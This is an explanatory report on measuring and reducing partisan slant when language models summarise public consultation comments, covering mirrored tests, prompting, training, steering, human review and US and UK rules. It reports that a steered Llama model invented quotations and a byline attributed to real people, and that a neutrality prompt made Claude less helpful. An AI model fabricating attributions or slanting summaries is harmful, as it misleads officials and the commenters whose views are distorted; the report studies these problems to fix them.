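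These figures are evidence against a simple rule that left-leaning models write left-leaning summaries. They don't rule out an effect of lean, because the 13 models come from three developers and so are closer to three independent cases than to 13. The FairNews classifier may also account for some of the tilt to the right.

### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would measure lean and slant on the same issues in many models. For each of about ten proposals, including some that the right supports, the researchers would measure every model's lean from both multiple-choice and written answers. They would then have each model summarize mirrored sets of comments on the same proposal and calculate *s*, the slant left after removing the majority effect. The main result would be the correlation between lean and *s* across models, with its uncertainty interval.

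The number of models needed depends on how strong the correlation *r* is. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

*n* = (2.8 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85. The models should come from as many developers as possible, since models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

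Noisy measurements would make the correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of lean × reliability of slant)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be only about 0.39. The study would then need either about 50 models or more repeated runs to make each score more reliable.

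The researchers should also check whether a model's lean on guns predicts its slant on guns better than its overall lean score does. If so, the published overall scores would be of little use for predicting slant, even though lean does carry over into the summaries. Recording each model's size and general summary quality would help to rule out the possibility that these differences, rather than lean, explain the slant, as they may in the Gemma figures.

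To test whether a model's lean causes slant in the task, the researchers could train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of one model and give both the same mirrored comments. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* provides two suitable sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions. Training on them shifted GPT-4.1's politics in opposite directions and changed its score on a mathematics test by no more than a percentage point, so a difference in slant would be unlikely to come from lost ability. The researchers should compare the two versions with each other and with the original, because even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. If *s* followed the trained lean, that would be direct evidence that lean transfers to the task.

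Even with a clear positive result, a buyer might still need the task test. Suppose slant has a standard deviation of 5 points across models and a correlation of 0.6 with lean. A prediction from the lean score would have a standard error of 5 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 4 points, which means a 95% range of about 8 points either way. In the gun docket, that range would include both a fair summary and one that made the 120 opponents and 80 supporters look evenly matched. With a correlation of 0.9, the range would shrink to about 4 points either way, and a buyer could reasonably use the score to decide which models to test first.

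## Reducing slant through inputs, prompts and training

Suppose a tool's summaries of the gun docket slant 6 points toward supporters of the permit in a mirrored test. Without modifying the model, the agency can change the input, the prompt or the number of summaries the tool writes. If that fails, someone with access to the model's internal numbers can retrain it or alter its calculations while it runs. The evidence for these remedies comes from tweets, reviews, news, parliamentary speeches and requests for political arguments, not public comments, so the agency needs to repeat the mirrored test after each change.

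### Removing cues about authors and users

The easiest remedy is to withhold information that the model doesn't need. The tool can replace each commenter's name, job and party with a number before the model reads the comment, and restore the details afterwards. This removes any slant that comes from the labels alone, such as the different treatment of identical statements from the Greens and the Freedom Party. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested the effect of labels, by having models evaluate narrative texts with and without a stated author, either a language model or a person of a given nationality. The stated author affected how much the models agreed with one another and with themselves.

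Some information about a commenter is evidence. If a sheriff writes that the office cannot process applications within six weeks, deleting "sheriff" weakens the comment. A reasonable rule is to delete headers and signatures but keep whatever the commenter's argument relies on. Someone should check the deletions, because software can easily remove too much or too little.

The text will still reveal much about the writer's politics. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify the party of the member of Congress who wrote a tweet, its answers were right 64.4% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers separated the parties far better, which suggests that those numbers contain more information about a writer's politics than the model's answers do. An opponent who writes "come and take it" may therefore reveal as much as one who writes "registered Republican".

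Officials should also give the model as little information about themselves as possible. Those who use a chatbot account should turn off its memory, because memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly toward the user's party. The prompt can describe the proposal as "a permit to buy a gun, with a $200 fee and a six-week wait" and leave out the state's reasons for it, though the model may then misread short comments that refer to those reasons.

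### Asking for neutrality and stating the counts

General instructions to be fair seem to do little. In *REFER*, Huang and colleagues measured how far the mix of opinions in a summary departed from the mix in its sources. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models had gaps of 33 to 38 points on political tweets and 27 to 31 on product reviews. Adding "be fair with your output" changed the gap on tweets by less than 1 point in the three larger models, and telling them "You are an unbiased person" had no larger effect.

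Such instructions can also make summaries less faithful to the speeches, as happened when Cunningham and colleagues told GPT-5 to give all speakers in a debate equal attention. Their regression implies that the score for the first speaker fell from about 0.50 to 0.32, and the scores for later speakers fell too, possibly because a summary that mentions everyone has less room for what each person said. Assigning the model a persona may not help either. In *DOCKET*, models that drafted comments mostly made the points that government and industry make, and persona prompts did not change this.

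A vague instruction also leaves the choice of standard to the model. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* told models which group each document belonged to and asked for a fair summary, but deliberately left "fair" undefined, which was useful for studying how models understand the word. In the gun docket, the same instruction would let the model choose between giving the opponents 60% of the space and giving them 50%.

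The *REFER* prompt, which is frequency-framed, tells the model to work out how many of the texts take each side and then write a summary that reflects those numbers. It draws on psychology, where people often reason better about "how many out of 100 cases" than about "how likely". On tweets, the prompt narrowed the gap by 0.7 points for GPT-4o, 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.1 for Llama 70B, but widened it by 3.1 for Llama 8B. (The caption of the results table labels these changes the other way round, but the text makes sense only if a lower score is fairer.) Also asking Llama 70B to think step by step brought its improvement to 5.3 points. Gaps of about 30 points or more still remained.

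The smaller Llama seems to have failed because it did not follow the instructions. In one example, it skipped the counting and gave a general assessment, while the larger model counted first. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) likewise describes frequency prompts as less consistent in smaller models, which may struggle with the counting step.

Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts in the prompt. They treat this result as an upper limit, because people who summarise reviews or tweets rarely know the counts. Agencies often do, since many consultations include a tick-box question about the proposal. The prompt for the gun docket could read, "Of these 200 comments, 120 oppose the permit and 80 support it. Give each side space in that proportion." The word "balanced", which appears in the *REFER* prompts, is better left out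 because a model could take it to mean half each.

If the counts in the prompt come from the model's own stance labels, they will include any labelling errors. With the 15 hunters mislabelled as supporters, a summary that followed the prompt exactly would give opponents 52.5% of the space instead of 60%.

### Summarising each side separately

The tool can also set how much space each side gets, rather than leaving that to the model. It could send the 120 opponents' comments and the 80 supporters' comments in separate requests, with limits of 300 and 200 words, and use ordinary software to put the two summaries on one page. If the model fills both limits, opponents will get 60% of the space and supporters 40%. If a model merged the summaries, it could still cut one side. Mixed and conditional comments need a third request, or the hunters will end up in a summary they would not accept.

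Even with word limits, the model could describe the supporters' evidence in detail and fill the opponents' 300 words with general "concerns". A comment with the wrong stance label would go into the other side's summary, where it could make that side look confused.

In the closest experiment, Cunningham and colleagues split debates by speech instead of by side. They had models turn each speech into a structured note with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. The models then combined the notes, either directly or after summarising all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately. This reduced the effect of speaking order but not the left's advantage.

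With the extra stage, however, both Claude models and GPT-5 represented the first speakers significantly less faithfully. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which summarising in stages improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened those of other kinds of text. Their template is still worth copying because it makes the model look for the same things in every comment, whichever side wrote it.

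### Choosing among several summaries

A model's summaries vary from run to run, so a tool can write several and keep the best. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested this on sets of short political texts from the left and the right. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of one side's view, and a second model scored each for coverage (how many of that side's main points it included) and faithfulness (how much of its content was in the original texts).

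Human annotators found that, on average, a single summary included 1.3 of about 4.4 main points, and the best of nine included 1.5. Having several models debate a summary, or one model criticise and revise its own, helped less. Choosing the best of nine is a small improvement that requires generating nine times as much text and scoring each summary.

It also depends on the scorer. To test possible scorers, Ri and colleagues built 370 pairs of texts and summaries in which they knew which main points were present. A model asked to rate coverage picked the better of two summaries 74% of the time. A model asked to rate faithfulness managed only 54%, barely better than guessing, while AlignScore, a program built to check facts, managed 77%. Other tests of judge models are a further reason for caution, since general-purpose judges agreed only weakly with people in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice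 in Deliberations?*

Total coverage is the wrong score for a docket with two sides. A summary that covers 90% of the opponents' comments and 50% of the supporters' covers 74% of the 200 comments overall. A summary that covers 70% of each side scores lower, at 70%, so the tool would reject it. A better rule is to pick the summary with the highest coverage for whichever side it covers less.

A tool could also select summaries by share of space. In the worked example, opponents get 52% of the original summaries on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest opponent share among nine summaries would average about 59%, close to the proportional share of 60%. But if the scorer's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, a summary scored at 60% gives opponents about 56% on average. The tester should therefore measure the chosen summaries with a different scorer.

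An agency can compare models in the same way, by running the mirrored test on several and using the one with the smallest slant. An official can also run two models on the same docket and check the comments for any point that only one model reports. Agreement between the models is less informative, since both may have the same slant.

### Training on better summaries

The next option is to change the model. Ri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama to prefer the high-scoring summaries from their selection experiment over the low-scoring ones. On average, the trained model's summaries included 1.7 of the 4.4 main points and added fewer unsupported ones. The method needs no human labels, but it would teach the model any preference the scorer has. The main results do not show whether the summaries improved equally for the left and the right.

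Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, built neutrality into the training of NeutraSum, a news summariser based on the older BART model. Besides rewarding it for matching summaries written by experts, they added a penalty:

penalty = |similarity(summary, left-wing articles) − similarity(summary, right-wing articles)|

If a summary has a similarity of 0.70 to the left-wing articles and 0.62 to the right-wing ones, the penalty is the difference, 0.08. A second term pushes the model's writing toward the experts' style and away from partisan text. The resulting summaries contained less emotionally biased language than other models' summaries.

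Both parts would cause problems in a comment tool. The penalty pulls every summary toward the midpoint between the sides, even if one side wrote 60% of the comments. Removing emotion would affect the angrier side more. In their news data, Liu and colleagues found significantly more intense language in left-wing outlets than in centrist ones.

### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues developed a method that rewards a model for treating opposing subjects alike. They first built a test called Polarized Contrastive Pairs from 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Planned Parenthood and the NRA, or labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. The model must describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, with five kinds of request for each description, such as asking for a paragraph or for supporting evidence. This gives 50 × 4 × 5, or 1,000, pairs of answers.

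The test has two measures. For *sentiment consistency*, a judge model checks both answers in a pair for 38 techniques that can favour one side, such as writing that one side "stated" something while the other "claimed" it, or hedging only the facts that one side dislikes. The judge marks each pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *helpfulness consistency*, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Both measures are averages, given as percentages.

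A model can do well on either measure alone without being fair. If it hedges every answer, it treats both sides alike but helps neither. If it enthusiastically argues whatever the user requests, it gets the top score for helpfulness but may still use fairer or more persuasive language for one side.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the measure averages the level of help across all subjects and does not compare left-wing subjects with right-wing ones. A model that helped fully with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped with everything. Tests of a tool that summarizes public comments need a separate figure for each side.

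For training, Phan and colleagues took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad a particular position, policy or person is, and the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is. The reward runs from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

The other half simply ask the model to tell the user about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge then placed the trained model's answer on a scale between them, where 1 is left, 3 is the midpoint and 5 is right, and also scored its helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two parts:

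| Answer | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores for neutrality and usefulness gives a neutral but evasive answer a lower reward than a substantive one with a slight slant.

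The team used this reward to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 was the judge in the final test, so the model could not succeed just by learning one judge's scoring patterns.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
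|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a neutrality prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. When three other judges scored it, its sentiment consistency ranged from 45% to 60%, still well above its starting point. It also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of paired requests, which uses different wording, so it probably learned more than how to handle one style of question.

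The last row of the table shows how a prompt can make a model bland. Phan and colleagues gave Claude the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app. Sentiment consistency rose by 11.5 points, helpfulness fell by 11.9, and many fully helpful answers became partly helpful. Measuring only slant would have shown the improvement but not the loss of helpfulness.

In all of these tests, the model described or argued about a subject rather than summarising comments. The training also rewards the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. That makes sense for a general question about gun control, but a proportional summary of the gun docket should give 60% of its space to one side. If the same reward were used for summaries, the model could learn to understate majorities.

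The midpoint also depends on the two example answers. If the right-wing example is weaker than the left-wing one, the midpoint moves left, and so does the model. Phan and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-5.5 would have been a poor source of examples, because the two answers were nearly indistinguishable in over half of its pairs. They chose Gemini, whose pairs were usable 98% of the time, but did not test examples written by people.

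A version for comment tools could use original and mirrored dockets as the pairs. The reward would be high when a summary covers both sides' arguments and swapping the sides doesn't change how well it covers them. An agency could try this on an open model but would depend on the supplier for a commercial one.

### Steering a model from inside

Steering changes the model's calculations while it writes and leaves its stored numbers alone. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can call *h*. The partisan pattern that Tam found is a direction, *w*, in the lists at layer 18. If *w* has length 1, this removes the partisan part of *h*:

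new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

The term in brackets measures how far *h* points along *w*. Adding more of *w* instead of removing it pushes the text toward one party.

Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The model continued "Bernie Sanders represents" as a plain biography, but it still continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care". The completion about repealing Obamacare kept a left-wing framing. Tam suggests that the model may store partisanship in more than one direction, that later layers may restore it, or that a general left lean may be spread through the whole model.

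Steering also led the model to invent sources. When Tam pushed the model to the right, it attributed a made-up quotation about Medicare for All to a real Republican congressman. Even with the partisan direction removed, one completion included a made-up opinion column byline naming a real law professor. In a summary of public comments, a false quotation would be worse than a 6-point slant. Removing the direction might also make it harder for the model to understand partisan comments, though Tam did not test this.

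Other projects build the direction from opposing answers to the Political Compass. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) does this at several layers, and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) aligns the directions across languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* also measures the length, coherence and word variety of the answers to check that steering has not damaged them. A fluent summary could pass these checks even if it left out every comment about the $200 fee.

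A steering direction that works on one docket may not work on another. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which steering worked on some inputs but had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. Steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so for most agencies it is currently more a research method than a practical option.

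### Retesting after a change

The retest should use the same mirrored inputs, the same scorer and the same number of runs as the first test, with only one change to the tool. As before, *m* is the majority effect and *s* is the slant toward supporters of the permit. The tester should also count how many of the commenters' main arguments each summary includes. If the docket contains eight, the results might be:

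| Version of the tool | Opponents' share, original | Supporters' share, mirror | *m* | *s* | Arguments included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 52% | 64% | −2 | 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Prompt: "give full weight to gun owners' objections" | 60% | 52% | −4 | −4 | 7 of 8 |
| Prompt with the true counts | 59% | 61% | 0 | 1 | 5 of 8 |

The mirror shows that the second version of the prompt overcorrects, and the tool now slants 4 points toward the opponents. A larger majority effect hides this slant in the original docket, where the opponents get exactly their 60%.

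The third version has nearly removed the slant. With 25 summaries of each input, the standard error of *s* is still 0.71, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. The standard error of the improvement is √(0.71² + 0.71²), or 1 point, which puts the improvement between about 3 and 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the third version also drops two arguments the original tool included. It may have reached the right proportions by adding sentences such as "many residents expressed strong opposition", which take up space without giving a reason. The agency could keep the counts in the prompt, add a list of arguments the summary must cover, and test again. It should also repeat the test for softening, because the shares and the count of arguments don't measure it.

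Testing many prompts can also make an ineffective one look useful. Suppose an agency tests ten prompts that all leave the slant at 6 points. By chance, the best of them will appear to have reduced it by about 1 point. The agency should therefore choose a prompt using one set of comments and test it on a separate set. The second set should include comments on a proposal that the right supports, because an instruction about gun owners may correct the summaries of this docket but have no effect, or the wrong effect, on the next one.

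## Human review, records and the rules for public bodies

A retest shows how a tool behaves on average, but officials act on a particular summary. People can check that summary against the comments, whichever model wrote it. The law in the United States and Britain requires public bodies to consider what people send them, but it barely covers how evenly a summary should treat two sides.

### Linking each sentence to its comments

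In a traceable summary, every sentence links to the comments it is based on. A reader who clicks on "many opponents object to the $200 fee" sees the 30 comments that mention the fee and can decide whether 30 out of 120 counts as many. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), purchasing guidance from the White House budget office, lists source-citation features among the things US agencies may ask vendors about when buying a model. Someone still has to check a sample of the links, because a model can link a sentence to a real comment that doesn't support it.

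Software can also use the links to list the comments that no sentence links to. Suppose that list contains 30 of the opponents' comments on the gun permit (25%) and 30 of the supporters' (37.5%). An official could read all 60 in an hour or two.

If a consultation has 20,000 unused comments, officials need to read a random sample from each side. If 10% of the unused comments contain an argument that the summary lacks, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. Even if a sample of 60 turns up no missing arguments, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, or 1,000 comments. If only one person noticed that the application form breaks another statute, a sample of 60 has a 0.3% chance of including that comment. For a rulemaking, officials should therefore also read every unused comment that cites a law or a study.

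### Reviewers from both sides

Officials at the Department for Transport review all of CAT's themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the team chose to use scarce staff time for this step, and that it expects the chance of finding every main theme to approach 100% with human review. The team may be right, but a complete list of themes can still have loaded labels, and officials with similar politics may all find the same label neutral.

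A department cannot easily pick its officials by party, but it can recruit reviewers from the people who ticked "support" or "oppose" on the consultation form. If three supporters and three opponents of the permit voted as one group, the label "gun safety" could pass with the votes of all the supporters and one opponent. Requiring a majority on each side prevents this but lets either side block any wording. If no wording passes, an official could print both sides' versions.

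### Asking participants to correct the draft

A public body can also show commenters the draft summary and ask them what is wrong with it. The best-known experiments with this kind of correction used the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind to help small groups find common ground.

Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then drafted new statements that took the criticisms into account, and the group voted again.

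Members endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators. They also approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort members had put in. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so its predictions of members' preferences are a possible source of slant. A model that predicted one side's preferences better than the other's could favour that side before anyone voted.

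The most important result for comment summaries is that correction made the statements more acceptable but gave minority views more than their share of the weight. The first statements had weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. In the gun docket, correction might give the 80 supporters more than 40% of the space. If outnumbered opponents gained just as much in another docket, this would be a majority effect rather than slant.

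The Habermas Machine also had a different aim, which was to find statements that both camps would endorse. Such a statement could report that everyone wants fewer gun deaths and leave out that 120 people want the state to drop the permit. The groups ended up less divided than they began, which is welcome in a deliberation, but a consultation has to report what people originally wrote. An agency that borrows the method should ask commenters whether the summary includes their point in terms they accept, not whether they agree with it.

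The people who reply may also come mostly from one side. If 40 opponents and five supporters send corrections, an agency that accepts them all could introduce a new slant. The agency should check each correction against the original comments and publish how many came from each side.

### Whether reviewers defer to the draft

People who check a machine's work often accept its mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. There is little direct evidence about officials who review comment summaries, but deference may partly explain why CAT scored higher when people started from its choices.

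The results for Consult show a similar pattern. In a test that DSIT completed in November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses themselves, and a senior adviser's labels counted as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. In the later benefits consultation, where reviewers started from Consult's choices, Consult did better than the reviewers. The reviewers' deference to the tool is only one possible explanation, because the tool may have improved between the two tests and the tests used different measures.

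Reviewers may well defer more to summaries than to theme labels. They can compare a label with the comment beside it, but a fluent summary doesn't show what it leaves out. To counter this, an official could read 20 random comments from each side and list their arguments before seeing the draft summary, then check whether the summary includes them.

A manager can also measure how much reviewers defer to the summaries by planting errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose the manager removes 20 of the opponents' arguments and 20 of the supporters' from a set of test summaries. If reviewers restore 12 of the opponents' arguments and 17 of the supporters', the human check is adding slant.

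### What US law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to answer significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). If the gun permit were a federal rule, an agency that never answered the point about the application form would risk losing in court, even if its summary gave each side equal space. A 6-point slant in the summary would not break any rule if the agency still answered every significant point.

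Former officials quoted by Lee warn that courts may overturn rules because of how agencies used AI. The law requires reasoned decision-making, and a computer scientist Lee cites points out that people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. That opacity seems a weaker ground for a challenge than a missed comment, because courts review the reasons an agency gives and have never been able to inspect the thoughts of the staff who read comments.

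People who challenge a rule may not know that the agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in a paper excerpted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings. Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. Dooling is mainly concerned with AI that drafts rules, but the same secrecy would make it harder to challenge the use of a slanted tool to process comments. Someone who suspects that an agency ignored an argument can check more easily, because the comments in a federal docket are generally public.

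The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This ban would not cover an unintended lean that came from training text or raters' tastes. The order also creates no right that outsiders can enforce, so a commenter could not sue under it if a summary left out their letter.

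The only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include bringing concepts such as systemic racism into a model's output. A faithful summary of the gun docket has to report the left-wing lawyer's fear that police will refuse permits to black applicants. The order probably allows this, because it makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts, and the comment is part of the prompt. But a cautious vendor might still train its model to avoid the subject, and the summary would then soften the lawyer's comment.

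OMB turned the order into purchasing requirements in December 2025. They apply to any language model an agency procures, however the agency uses it, except free open-source models. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, changes made by resellers, and results of bias tests such as paired political prompts.

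Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Another weakness is that the required reporting process is for agency staff. Commenters are most likely to notice that a summary dropped their point, but they do not use the tool. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

In late 2026 the order was still in force, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced a new contract clause on 28 September that took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts"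 toward accuracy and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for bias, and contractors have seven days to report any change that makes outputs materially more biased.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance mandatory and supplied contract language that its departments can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*).

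### What UK law requires

English courts judge consultations by four rules from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. Ministers have long relied on officials' summaries, so using one is unlikely to break the last rule, though a summary that hid a main objection might.

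It is less clear whether someone has to read every response. In its May 2025 record on Consult, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about using AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered", and it was working on them with lawyers.

Central government departments publish records like this one under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The record names the model, describes each step from the expanded question to the final themes, and lists the main risks. DSIT has also released the code, so an outsider could run a version of the tool on other comments. But the record describes the tool in general rather than its use in any one consultation. It lists no appeals process, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions.

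Like the tool's later evaluations, the record does not split its figures by side. Consult agreed with the senior adviser on about 85% of stance labels, roughly as often as the human labellers did. That figure is compatible with errors spread evenly across both sides or confined to one. At the same error rate, the tool would mislabel 30 of the 200 comments in the gun docket. If every mislabelled comment moved to the other side, evenly spread errors would change the tally from 120–80 to 114–86. If all 30 errors affected opponents, the tally would become 90–110 and the majority would switch.

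### Which safeguards would detect a 6-point slant

In a 500-word summary, a difference of six percentage points is 30 words, or about two sentences. Few readers would notice it without a fair version to compare it with.

| Safeguard or rule | Would it detect the slant? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each sentence for accuracy | No | Every sentence can be true |
| Links, with words counted by side | Partly | They show the gap from the chosen standard, but not its cause |
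| Sampling unused comments | Sometimes | It finds missing arguments, but not lost space |
| Theme approval by both sides | No | It tests the labels and groupings, not the summary |
| Correction by participants | Rarely | Each person mainly knows what one comment said |
| US duty to answer significant comments | No | It concerns issues, not space |
| US neutrality rules | Not as written | They require no test on comments |
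| UK consultation law | No | Only a serious distortion would be likely to matter |
| UK algorithm record | No | Consult's record gives no results by side |
| Mirrored test | Yes, with enough runs | It separates slant from the majority effect |

For a single docket, the links are the most practical of these checks. If they show that opponents wrote 60% of the comments but got 52% of the summary's words, an official can correct the summary without knowing whether slant or a majority effect caused the gap.

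GSA's right to test models for bias would also let the government run a mirrored test, though it doesn't have to. The seven-day notice is less useful because a slant present from the start is not a change, and a vendor that tests only its model's answers to political questions might never learn how the model summarises comments.

### What to publish

To let an outsider judge the result, a public body should publish:

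- the standard for dividing space and the rule for counting form letters, before the consultation opens;
- the comments, with private details removed, and the tally for each side;
- the model version, prompts, background text and filter settings used for that consultation;
- the summary with its links, and a list of the comments that no sentence uses;
- the model's draft beside the final version, with the corrections that participants sent;
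- error rates for each side, and the mirrored test's result with its margin of error.
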